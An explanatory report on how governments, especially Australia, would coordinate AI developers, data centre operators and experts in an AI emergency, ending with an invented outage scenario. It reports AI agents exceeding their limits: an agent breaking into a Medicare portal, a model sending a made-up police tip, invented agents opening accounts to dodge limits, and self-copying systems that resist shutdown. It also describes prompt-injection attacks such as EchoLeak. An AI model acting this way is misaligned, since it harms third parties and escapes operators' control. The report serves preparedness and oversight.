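# AI companies, outside experts and data centre operators in government crisis coordination

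## What crisis coordination is and who takes part

Crisis coordination means getting ministers, public agencies and outside organisations to act together in an emergency. Most governments keep a standing arrangement for it, because the people who understand a failure, the people who can repair it and the people with legal authority over it seldom work in the same organisation. For example, the engineers who can restart a broken gas plant work for the company that owns it. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this problem harder. A small number of private companies train the most capable AI models, other companies run the data centres that the models need, and those firms and a few outside researchers hold much of the knowledge of how the models go wrong. If an AI system caused a national emergency, a government would need help from all of them, and most governments have not settled how they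 would get it.

### How a government runs a national emergency

National crisis systems tend to have a lead agency for each type of emergency, a written plan for it, and a body that can call everyone needed into one meeting. They also need a role for the owners of whatever has failed, which are often private companies. Australia is a useful example because its government publishes the rules and had to deal with an AI incident in 2026.

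Those rules are in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2024), which had only minor administrative changes in its 2025 edition. Each hazard on its list, from floods and pandemics to terrorism and radiation accidents, has a lead minister, a coordinating agency, a senior official and at least one national plan. In a serious cyber incident, the minister for cyber security leads, the Department of Home Affairs coordinates, and officials work from the Australian Cyber Response Plan. An energy shortage has a different minister, department and set of plans, one of which belongs to the Australian Energy Market Operator, a company that governments and energy businesses own together. State governments respond first to events on their own territory.

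The Australian government's role in a crisis depends on how severe the crisis is. At the lowest of four tiers, the coordinating agency only provides support. At the two middle tiers, it coordinates the federal response. At the top tier, for crises that overwhelm ordinary systems, the National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) takes over coordination and the prime minister becomes lead minister.

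In Australia, the National Coordination Mechanism calls people together in a crisis. Officials set it up during the COVID-19 pandemic and thought it worked well enough to make permanent, according to Emergency Management Australia's *National Coordination Mechanism*. Earlier arrangements mostly covered planning among governments, but the new body also brought in companies and not-for-profit groups, according to The Strategist's *Coordinating Australia’s response to natural disasters and national crises* (2023).

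NEMA's *National Coordination Mechanism* describes how the mechanism works. A federal agency, a state, an industry or a charity can ask for a meeting, but a deputy head of NEMA decides whether to hold one. NEMA then invites people harmed by the crisis, people who know something about it and people who might be able to stabilise it. Invitees often pass the invitation on to their own contacts. There are no standing members, so attending one meeting does not guarantee an invitation to the next. Participants share what they know, agree on what the problem is, consider the knock-on effects and decide who will do what. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet gives the mechanism a formal reporting line to the National Security Committee of Cabinet, where ministers make the major decisions.

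The mechanism has no power to compel anyone. Its designer, Joe Buffone, wrote in *Criticality of Emergency Communications* (2024) that it "exerts no command and control" and that taking part is "entirely voluntary". NEMA lists "assigns responsibility for solutions" among its features, which is compatible with this because participants accept a task and carry it out under the authority they already have. A company that declines an invitation, or attends but says little, breaks no rule of the mechanism, though other laws may bind it.

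The response to the 2022 theft of customer data from Medibank, a private health insurer, shows how this can work when a company owns the system that failed. Home affairs minister Clare O'Neil activated the mechanism to bring the security agencies together, and staff from the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency) and the federal police went into the company to assess the damage and fix any remaining security weaknesses, as The Mandarin reported in *O’Neil invokes new cyber powers as Medibank hack explodes*.

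Britain does something similar through COBR, crisis meetings of ministers, officials and invited outsiders named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. One department leads on each type of emergency. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency coordinates the federal response to most disasters under the National Response Framework. For a major cyber attack, federal agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group and bring in the affected companies.

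### What counts as an AI crisis

An AI crisis is an event in which an advanced AI system plays a part in a serious threat to public safety or national security. This definition is slightly reworded from *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), an article in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. The word "serious" excludes lesser harms in which AI plays a part, such as fraud by someone who drafts emails with a chatbot.

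Such events usually fall into three kinds. The first is misuse by people. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) gives the example of a state that uses several accounts with an AI provider to run hacking operations.

The second is loss of human control, in which a system does things that nobody asked for and that its operators cannot or do not stop. Information Age reported a minor case in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, after the portal blocked its request for some data. People who plan for national emergencies of this kind have in mind systems that manipulate financial markets, or that copy themselves and resist being shut down.

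The third is cascading failure, where a fault spreads without anyone intending harm or any system exceeding its limits. Suppose that hospitals, freight companies and electricity retailers all schedule their work with the same model, and the developer releases a flawed update. All of them could start making the same mistake on the same morning, and none would know at first that the others had the problem too.

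Officials also ask whether the AI system in any of these events was the target of the harm or its source. Raunak and Cihon, who work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), put model theft and tampering with training data in the first group. Ordinary cyber security practice helps a great deal with these. They put harm from an AI system's use or malfunction in the second group, because a system can do damage even when no intruder has touched it. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering splitting its incident guidance in the same way, with one part for attacks and possibly another for misuse and malfunction.

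American agencies now have a formal term, "control incident", for cases in which the AI is the source. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance that NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines it as an incident in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. (American officials write "super intelligence" where others write "AI" because of a 2026 executive order, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) A near-miss is an event that could easily have become a control incident but did not.

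Control incidents need not involve hacking. An agent might move machinery, make payments or contact outsiders without permission. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* mentions a case from July 2026 in which one of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police.

Under the definition, the agencies count an agent as "instructed" even when its instructions come from an attacker. For example, one agent might send a company's money to a stranger because it read a web page in which a thief had hidden a command, a trick called prompt injection. Another might make the same transfer unprompted, and only that would be a control incident. The bank sees the same transfer in both cases, and the only way to tell them apart is to look at the records of what each agent read and did, which the developer or the operator holds. Responders should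 look for a thief in the first case, but in the second they should probably pause every similar agent, since the next one may do the same thing. A government that cannot see those records may well call the wrong people first.

The TechRadar article, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, called the agencies' exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot. The executive also pointed out that about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party, while the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells security services to potential victims, but the point is fair, and victims also need to take part in crisis coordination.

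### Sharing, reporting and responding

"Information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" mean different things, but people often use them interchangeably, which muddles arguments about AI emergencies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, distinguished between them at a NIST workshop in May 2026. The table follows its slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

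| | Purpose | Timing | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Learning from each other and preventing harm | Continuous | Many ways, among companies, researchers, government and civil society |
| Incident reporting | Keeping authorities aware and able to oversee | After an incident, within a set period | One way, usually from company to authority |
| Incident response | Containing the harm and repairing the damage | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Back and forth among those dealing with it |

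When a developer discovers a way to trick its model into ignoring its safety rules, warning rival developers, whose models may have the same weakness, is information sharing. If someone then uses the trick to break into a hospital's network, formally notifying the authority that the law specifies is incident reporting. Cutting off the attacker's account and helping the hospital restore its systems is incident response. A company can do any one of these well and the others badly. The Forum warned governments not to assume that a duty to report gives anyone the capacity to respond. That seems clearly right, because a notice can arrive on time at an office where nobody knows what to do with it.

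Its warning against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis needs more caution. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to meet those deadlines. Participants in the same workshop also warned, MeriTalk reported, that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. A notice that comes after a thorough analysis may be excellent and still arrive too late to be any use in an emergency. (One common way round this is to ask for a short early notice and a full account later.)

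The boundaries are also less clear than the table suggests. NIST, NSA and CISA encourage companies to tell two federal centres about control incidents and near-misses even where no law requires it. These notices are one-way and come after the event, like reports, but are voluntary, like sharing. The Forum named companies' internal teams and affected parties as the key actors in incident response and did not mention government. That fits a breach at a single firm, but in a national emergency ministers may have to choose which services to protect, or warn the public, while the company is still working on the fault. Crisis coordination exists to connect the government's work with the company's.

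### The newcomers

Australia's mechanism already has ways of reaching banks, power companies and telephone networks. It has far less experience with three other groups.

Frontier developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models. They hold the models and the records of what their agents did, and they can change or withdraw a model.

Data centre operators run the buildings, power, cooling, networks and rented computers that AI systems use. They include cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet. An operator may know very little about what a customer's model is doing but still be able to cut power to the computers it runs on. Some companies, including Google, both develop AI and operate data centres.

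The last group is independent experts, meaning academics, specialist testing firms and non-profit researchers. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks. Like the independent experts, they can examine a model without having to sell it. Australia's institute monitors, tests and analyses new models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. Britain has an AI Security Institute, and the American counterpart is a centre within NIST.

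Older industries, such as banking and electricity, each have their own information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which member companies exchange warnings with each other and with government. A bank that spots a new kind of fraud can alert its competitors through the ISAC without making the problem public. American industries began setting up ISACs after a presidential directive in 1998. The Frontier Model Forum has a mandate to provide something similar for AI developers, and its channels cover weaknesses in models, threats to them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Australia relies more on its Trusted Information Sharing Network, a set of groups for the owners of critical infrastructure. NEMA can invite the chairs of those groups to a crisis meeting or ask them to pass invitations on.

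### What people disagree about

Few people dispute that a government would need these groups in an AI emergency, but people disagree about whether their cooperation should be compulsory. Some favour voluntary partnership, as in Australia's current mechanism, because they think companies talk more freely to officials they know and do not fear. Others want legal duties to report incidents and to cooperate. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that for now they could choose whether to do so. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised such a law the following month, as Reuters reported in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

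A duty to report does not specify what a company must do next, so some people would also give governments a direction power, meaning a legal power to order a company to act, or to stop acting, in an emergency. People also disagree about whether AI needs its own crisis plan or whether officials can adapt existing plans.

The case for compelling companies to warn governments is weaker if they already do so promptly. If secrecy rules or the fear of lawsuits keep people quiet, a safe harbour might achieve more than a penalty. A safe harbour is a rule that limits how information a company reports can be used against it. Electricity, telecommunications and finance have had emergencies in which private firms ran the affected systems. Their experience should be useful, though it is debatable how closely a blackout resembles a misbehaving AI model. Governments also have to decide whose advice to take,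 because the company that best understands a failing model may also lose the most money if ministers switch it off.

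## What developers, data centre operators and experts can each do

A response to an AI emergency involves roughly five jobs: noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause, containing the harm, restoring services and telling the public. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) lists regulators, infrastructure operators, AI companies, cloud providers and civil society as the groups that would have to act, and finds that none of them has authority across the whole problem. How much each group can contribute depends largely on what it can see. Data centre operators see less than their control of the machines might suggest.

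### What a data centre operator can see

A data centre owner that only rents out space sees the least of what runs in its building. In this arrangement, called colocation, the tenant brings its own computers. The owner supplies racks or cages, electricity up to a set limit, cooling and physical security, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Equinix, which runs such buildings, says in its guide *What is colocation?* that the tenant "retains ownership and ultimate control over its servers". The owner knows who the tenant is and how much power it draws, and can cut that power, but it normally has no login to the machines. If the tenant is itself a cloud provider, the owner won't know whose work is running on them.

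A cloud provider owns the computers as well, so it knows more. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes what providers collect, based on their privacy policies and on interviews. They hold customers' names, payment details and internet addresses. Their billing records list which machines a customer rented and for how long, and their monitoring systems record power use and the traffic between machines. With this information, a provider can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one for users. But providers build their services so that they cannot normally inspect a customer's code or data, so a provider may know that a customer ran thousands of AI chips all night without knowing which model was on them or what it was asked to do. Customers can also give false names, although faking the billing records would be very hard.

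Cloud providers can use business records to investigate how a customer uses their services without opening the customer's files. In 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings from mass phone surveillance. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had not opened the unit's files. Its reviewers instead read financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence about the unit's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of those services. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. The review took about six weeks to reach this point, which would be too slow in an emergency.

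A developer that runs its own data centres, such as Google, can examine what its models did and check the chips they ran on. But when an outside customer rents Google's computers to run some other model, Google sees no more than any other cloud provider would.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Developers have the best early view of the models they host. Every request passes through their systems, so they can spot forty accounts behaving in the same unusual way when each victim sees only the activity that affects it. Governments depend heavily on developers for this information. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, found that detection relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with limited outside checking. A model may also behave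 differently in a test than in real use.

Data centre operators notice unusual use of their machines. Independent experts have no live data, so they are seldom the first to notice a problem. They help beforehand by finding a model's weaknesses, which gives responders an idea of what to look for.

The victim will often raise the alarm without knowing that AI is involved. Japan's AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) expects many AI incidents to look like ordinary cyber incidents until someone analyses the cause. A bank that thinks it has been hacked will call the cyber security agency first, and hours may pass before anyone thinks of calling an AI developer.

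### Finding the cause

The developer or the business that deployed an agent holds most of the evidence about its behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the information investigators need into three groups. Activity logs record the instructions an agent received, the web pages and files it read, its written reasoning and the actions it took. System records cover how the developer built the model and what changed in each version. Tool records cover the browsers, accounts and programs the agent could use, and the user who granted the permissions holds some of these records.

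One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant hand over confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw, Microsoft fixed it, and public notices described what had happened, but outsiders cannot tell from those notices why the attack worked. The assistant may have mistaken the email's text for a request from its user, or it may have recognised the trick and complied anyway. These failures would need different fixes, and only someone with the logs and Microsoft's change records could tell which one occurred.

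Logs also help with attribution, which means identifying who is responsible for an act. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that logs can link an agent's behaviour to particular choices by a user. The developer can then match the account to a payment card or to other accounts, though a careful criminal will have used false details, and the police will have to do the rest of the identification.

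Developers keep these records for a limited time, if at all. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have no data retained. An early request to preserve evidence is therefore one of the more useful steps a government can take, and it requires little effort. The request should also cover the faulty model, because investigators need the same version and settings to reproduce a failure, and a developer rushing to replace that version may not think to keep a copy.

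Developers may be unable to explain a failure even when they have the records. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models flatter users excessively, and the company could only hypothesise that several changes, which looked good separately, had combined badly. An agent's written reasoning also does not always accurately describe how it reached its decision. *TSGuard* (2025), a study of AI work on rented computers, found that hardware trouble, particularly in the specialised chips, caused more than half the failures. Customers do not control that hardware, and providers cannot see the settings of customers' tasks, so neither can rule out a fault on the other's side without help.

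Disputes over blame arise easily. The Japanese institute imagines a factory whose planning agent reads a report containing a hidden command and ships goods in the middle of the night. The developer tells the factory that the model is working normally, while the company that supplied the agent says the agent received an unexpected command. The factory has no logs to check either claim against.

Independent experts are most useful at this point. Given access, they can rerun the failure, compare the logs with the company's story and test whether the repair works. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers prepare for this with secure on-site access or special connections for investigators, and point to the British and American institutes' testing of an OpenAI model before its release in 2024. Without access, experts can only probe the version on public sale, which may no longer be the one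 that failed. (Whether experts with ties to the companies can judge them fairly is a separate problem.)

### Containing the harm

Developers have the most precise controls. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), they can cut off a customer's access, restrict what agents may do, freeze customers' ability to adapt a model, or roll back to an earlier version they know is safe. A business that uses the model can switch off its own application. The Japanese institute recommends acting on the smallest part that will stop the harm, such as one outside connection, and keeping the rest running. It warns that people who cannot tell which part is at fault tend to shut everything down, which is a good reason to collect evidence while the fault is still active.

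Rolling back to an earlier version has side effects. It may undo a security fix that came with the newer version, and it may remove features that customers have built their work around.

A cloud provider's controls are less precise. It can isolate machines from the network, close an account or turn the machines off. *Governing Through the Cloud* rated closing an account as highly feasible, since providers do it routinely, but found that providers could not block one particular model without looking at customers' code or data. Cloud companies therefore could not quickly remove every copy of a named model at a government's request. The paper suggested that new techniques might make this possible by letting customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest of it. The owner of a data centre building can only cut a tenant's power, which shuts down everything the tenant runs there.

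Closing an account may also just move the problem to another provider. According to press reports collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Israeli unit appears to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of The Guardian's story, well before Microsoft acted, and planned to take it to Amazon's cloud. An AI system with access to money and accounts might do the same much faster.

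Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests different measures for accidents and for systems that resist control. If many agents are reacting to each other too quickly for people to step in, an automatic cut-out like a stock exchange's trading halt may be enough, and it can reset quickly. For a system that resists control, Gruetzemacher proposes planned steps that begin with closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, then move to shutting down networks and computing and, at the extreme, electricity. These are proposals for disasters that have not happened, but one rule applies to incidents of any size. Responders have to remove the cause before they lift containment, or the trouble starts again, for example because a system that resists control might have left dormant copies elsewhere.

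In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 things a government might need to do against a set of imagined AI crises. They judged that coordination would help in nearly all of the crises but seldom decide the outcome. Containing a deployed model would be decisive in about a third, more than anything else they rated. They also judged that a government could do only one of the 13 without preparation. The team did the scoring itself, with at most two ratings for each item, and calls the results illustrative, so the exact shares mean little. The general pattern is plausible, since a government that has never spoken to a cloud provider's security team will struggle to get a quick answer from it in a crisis.

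None of the developer's controls work on a model that people can download. The release is a file of weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model without contacting its developer. The developer can take down the download page, publish a warning or release a safer version, but it cannot recall the copies and receives no logs from them. Somani and colleagues add that users can modify these models with little oversight, which makes trouble harder to detect. The remaining option is to control the machines, which works only if the copy runs on a rented computer and somebody can work out which one. Much the same is true of a stolen model. An open release is better for experts, because they can study the file without asking permission.

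### The harm from switching off, and the way back

A mistaken shutdown in May 2026 gives some idea of the disruption containment can cause. Google Cloud had found a surge of abuse, mostly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts, and an automated sweep suspended Railway's account along with others. Railway hosts other firms' software and has about three million users and ten million services, according to TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (2026).

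*Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) gives Railway's timeline of the outage. Google restored Railway's account within 20 minutes of Railway's first alarm, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Storage, computers and networks each needed separate repair, and the last of the storage took nearly an hour and a half to return. Railway's own machines and those it used at Amazon kept running, but the directory that told internet traffic how to reach them was at Google, so their services became unreachable when saved copies of the directory expired. As the systems came back, the flood of repeated requests led GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code, to limit Railway's connections, which blocked logins again. InfoQ (2026) reported that Railway's customers could not retrieve their own backups during the outage.

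Google's automated system handled this account like any other. Hospitals and banks buy services from firms that buy from other firms, so a provider may cut off a hospital even if no hospitals appear on its customer list. A hospital also may not know which cloud its booking software depends on. Operators can keep essential services running by leaving those services' machines on while isolating others, or by moving the services to spare capacity, but only if someone has told them which services are essential.

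Developers make this kind of mistake as well. Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, after automated systems flagged them and staff reviewed the result. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reported the complaint of Belo's technology chief, who said that Anthropic's message did not name the rule the firm had broken and that the only way to appeal was an online form. Anthropic later restored the accounts. The interruption was an expensive nuisance for Belo, but a hospital using the same model to sort emergency patients could not wait for an appeal through an online form.

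Businesses can reduce the disruption from a shutdown by arranging a substitute model in advance, though staff then have two systems to learn. Gruetzemacher argues that ministers will be more willing to approve a shutdown if they know the country can cope with it. If nobody has mapped what depends on a service, ministers may hesitate until the AI system is doing more harm than stopping it would.

### Telling the public

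Each company knows part of what the public needs to hear. The developer can count the accounts and models involved, and the operator can estimate when services will return. Telling people whether to carry cash or which hospital to go to is the government's job. Companies may also give conflicting versions of events. Railway said that Google had not contacted customers before the sweep, while TechRadar learned that Google had earlier warned affected users about suspicious activity. Experts can help officials check such claims before a minister repeats them on television.

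The table puts the jobs together.

| Job | Developer | Data centre operator | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The only party that sees requests to its hosted models across all customers. Cannot see copies that others run. | Sees unusual use of machines, power and networks. Cannot tell what a customer's model is doing. | Can warn beforehand where a model is weak. Have no live data. |
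| Find the cause | Holds the usage logs, account data, change records and the version that failed. May still not understand the failure. | Holds hardware fault records. A cloud provider also has customers' identities and billing; a building owner knows only its tenant. Neither can read the customer's work. | Can rerun a failure and judge the company's account of it. Need the company's access, except with downloadable models. |
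| Contain | Can close accounts, limit agents or roll back a model. Cannot recall downloaded copies. | A cloud provider can isolate machines or close an account, but cannot pick out one model. A building owner can only cut power. | Can advise whether a narrower measure would work. Cannot switch anything off. |
| Restore | Can supply a repaired or substitute model. Does not know everything that depends on it. | Can bring back machines, storage and networks, and keep essential customers running. May not know who its customers serve. | Can test a repair before access resumes. Cannot vouch for systems they have not examined. |
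| Tell the public | Knows which models and how many accounts were involved. | Knows which machines are down and roughly for how long. | Can explain the fault and check the companies' claims. |

### An invented emergency, hour by hour

The following events are invented, and the timings are guesses. The scenario uses the Australian arrangements because they are public.

An Australian software firm sells AI agents that chase unpaid invoices. Half of them run on computers the firm rents in Sydney and use an American developer's model over the internet. To save money, the firm runs the other half with a downloaded model on computers it rents from a different cloud provider in Dublin.

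At 5 pm on a Thursday in Sydney, a national payments network changes the wording of an error message. The agents treat the new message as a temporary fault and retry every unpaid invoice. When the network limits their retries, they open new merchant accounts to get round the limit, without being told to. Soon one card payment in five is failing across the country. The network's engineers see a flood of requests from two cloud companies and assume it is an attack. They could block both clouds, but thousands of online shops also send their payments from them.

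At 6 pm the network calls the Australian Signals Directorate and both cloud providers. The Sydney provider finds the account in minutes. It knows the firm's name, its payment card and how many machines it has, but not what the machines are doing. It agrees to contact the firm but refuses to tell the network the firm's name. The Dublin provider offers only a web form, and it is 7 am there. The response stalls here for the first time, because the network has the evidence of harm but only the Sydney provider has the name.

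The Department of Home Affairs asks NEMA to convene the National Coordination Mechanism, which meets at 8 pm with banks, supermarkets, the network and the Sydney provider. Nobody invites an AI developer, since nobody has mentioned AI. The minister tells the public that a cyber attack is under way.

The invoicing firm finally returns the Sydney provider's call at 9 pm and recognises its own agents. Its stop command no longer reaches them because the flood of retries has overwhelmed the system that controls the agents. The firm rings the developer's support line, where it is 2 am, and cannot get through. An official at Australia's AI safety institute happens to have a mobile number for someone on the developer's safety team and reaches them on it.

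By 10 pm the developer has joined the meeting and searched its logs. It finds no hidden command from an outsider, so this looks like a control incident and the police can stop looking for a thief. The institute's experts ask for the logs to check this, and the developer sends extracts. It saves the records and closes the firm's access. The Sydney agents stop, and the failure rate drops by about half. The developer correctly reports that its model is no longer involved, and several people at the meeting think the emergency is over.

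Half an hour later the failures are still coming, all of them now from Dublin. The institute's experts notice that these agents word their requests differently, and the firm confirms that they use the downloaded model. The model's maker can do nothing, but the Dublin cloud provider can switch off the machines the agents run on. Australian officials have little power to order a company to do that in Ireland, so they call the Irish government's cyber security agency and ask it to approach the provider.

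The provider answers at midnight and offers to suspend the firm's whole account. The firm then mentions that the same account runs a prescription payment service for 900 pharmacies. The response stalls again because nobody has decided beforehand who chooses whether to suspend the account. The Australian health minister is responsible for the pharmacies, the treasurer is worried about the payments network, and the Irish provider, which owns the machines, wants a written request before it cuts anyone off.

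At 2 am the provider's engineers suggest a narrower step. They can tell from network records, without opening any files, which machines are sending traffic to the payments network. They copy the storage as evidence and isolate those machines, leaving the pharmacy service alone, and the failures stop.

On Friday, banks have to reverse hundreds of thousands of duplicate charges. The experts test the firm's corrected agents on a copy of the payments system before the developer restores access. The providers look for other accounts that the agents may have opened. The minister has to correct the earlier announcement of a cyber attack, since there was no attacker.

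Most of those nine hours were spent finding the right person or waiting for a decision, and preparation can shorten both. The Strategist suggests agreeing in advance who can authorise which measures. Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file "if this happens, we will do that" plans, including thresholds and resources, so that officials could compare them and find gaps. In the invented case, a filed plan might well have provided a telephone number in place of the Dublin web form. It would have helped with the pharmacies only if the invoicing firm, which is far too small to be an obvious candidate for the registry, had told its provider about them.

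## Adapt existing crisis plans or write one for AI

Australia has chosen, for now, to keep handling major AI incidents under "existing processes and frameworks", including the crisis management framework with its list of hazards and lead ministers. The government set out this approach in *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of its December 2025 National AI Plan, and promised to consider how AI harms fit into that framework, so that each agency would know its role. Regulators would continue to deal with harms in their own fields, with help from the new AI Safety Institute.

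Two months later, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler argued in The Strategist that the government should give AI its own place on the list and write a crisis plan for it. According to Open Forum's reprint of the article, *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Sadler runs Good Ancestors, a charity that makes policy proposals about Australia's biggest risks, and Grundy is a policy officer there. Sadler previously worked on disaster planning.

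### The case for a separate plan

Their argument depends on how Australia's framework defines a cyber incident. It is an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data, meaning that somebody has read something they shouldn't have, changed it or stopped it from working. A ransomware gang can do all of that to a hospital in one night. Cyber responders have good routines for such attacks. They find how the intruder got in, close that route, remove the intruder and restore the systems from clean copies.

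Many AI incidents involve no intruder and no damaged system. Officials might still use the cyber plan because no other existing plan fits better. The cyber security minister would then take charge, and most people at the meeting would be specialists in intrusions. Possibly nobody from the company that trained the model would be there. Grundy and Sadler add that most of the people who could diagnose an AI failure have never dealt with Australia's emergency system, and that they should not first encounter it during a crisis.

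Under Grundy and Sadler's proposal, officials would get to know these people beforehand, partly through the Trusted Information Sharing Network. The plan would list the available measures, such as restricting access to a model or isolating the systems it runs on, and state who may authorise each one and which essential services it would disrupt. It would also cover events abroad, since many of the models, computers and companies are overseas, and would give defence and foreign affairs officials a practical way to contact Washington. Grundy and Sadler also want a review of the law on critical infrastructure, which does not treat advanced AI computing or the running of models as a distinct source of risk.

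### Two test cases

The article offers two examples of AI incidents that a cyber plan would miss. They come out differently.

In the first, a chatbot coaches someone through making a biological weapon. The definition plainly does not cover this, because the user logs in to their own account, the chatbot stays up, and nobody steals or alters any data. Officials would probably not open the cyber plan anyway, because they would be likely to hear first about an unusual illness or about what the police found in somebody's garage. Australia's framework already covers pandemics and terrorism, with a minister and a plan for each, and doctors and detectives are the right people to call. They would also need the developer, which could check whether other accounts had asked the same questions and how far this user had got. A page in the terrorism plan with the developer's telephone number and an agreed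 reason for calling it might well be enough.

Grundy and Sadler's argument is much stronger for the second example, an agent that escapes its operator's control and copies itself. If the agent gets onto new machines with stolen passwords, that is a break-in, and cyber responders are useful. But if it rents computers with money it has permission to spend, it has broken into nothing, and perhaps nobody has been harmed yet, so the event doesn't belong under terrorism, energy or any other hazard. The cyber team would look for an attacker who does not exist. The people who can act are the developer and several cloud providers, perhaps in different countries, and no minister is obviously in charge.

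The Medicare incident of June 2026 does not fit neatly into either category. The agent broke into a portal, which meets the cyber definition, and the government called the case an "AI-driven cyber incident". But officials needed more than cyber specialists to review it. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists the participants as the prime minister's department, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, the Office of AI, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, the agency whose portal was breached. The government published 18 recommendations in November but unfortunately not the findings, which might show whether the cyber arrangements slowed anyone down.

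### The case for adapting what exists

Somebody has to know AI is involved before they open a separate AI plan, a weakness that Grundy and Sadler do not discuss. In the previous section's invented payments emergency, four hours passed before anyone mentioned AI, and even a perfect AI plan would have gone unused until then. The first responders will usually work from the plan for whatever harm they can see. If that plan includes the question "could an AI system be doing this?", they may ask it early.

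An all-hazards framework also keeps its staff in practice, because they use the same method of calling people together, briefing ministers and moving resources for floods, cyber attacks and power failures. An AI crisis team that waits years for its first emergency will lose people, and its contact list will go out of date.

American policy leans towards adapting existing plans. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House instructed agencies to build AI into existing incident response doctrine. The Frontier Model Forum also advises governments to work through existing institutions. This advice is sensible, even though the Forum's members would presumably prefer not to answer to a new body.

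Much of an existing crisis plan would carry over to AI. For example, the draft update of the US National Cyber Incident Response Plan uses a six-step severity scale, which Matthews describes in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. White covers unconfirmed or insignificant incidents, and black means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. The steps depend on the damage, so an official could place a runaway agent on the scale today without deciding whether it counts as a hacker. Adapting a plan can be slow, though. The US plan dates from 2016, and the draft update appeared in December 2024. Australia should be faster, since the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviews its framework every year.

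Companies are in much the same position. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes in *Thought for the week* (2026) that many organisations have tested their plans against ransomware, stolen passwords and data theft, both in exercises and in real incidents, but not many have updated them for AI. Reusing existing plans therefore makes sense only if organisations update them.

Existing emergency laws can also apply to AI too easily. Many American states wrote theirs with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, and often defined a disaster so broadly that any "man-made" threat to life or property qualifies. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that a governor could therefore use sweeping powers over AI in ways no legislator had considered. Cato wants objective triggers in place before an emergency, so even people who distrust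 new government structures see a need for some provisions specific to AI.

### Planning for abilities instead of predictions

Both sides of this argument sort emergencies by type and then ask which plan fits. In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues, whose ratings of 13 government abilities the previous section described, proposed starting instead with what a government must be able to do, because prediction has a poor record. Britain's risk register ranked an influenza pandemic as the top risk from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. AI is even harder to forecast, and the register treats it as a slow-moving pressure, so it gets little attention as a possible sudden emergency.

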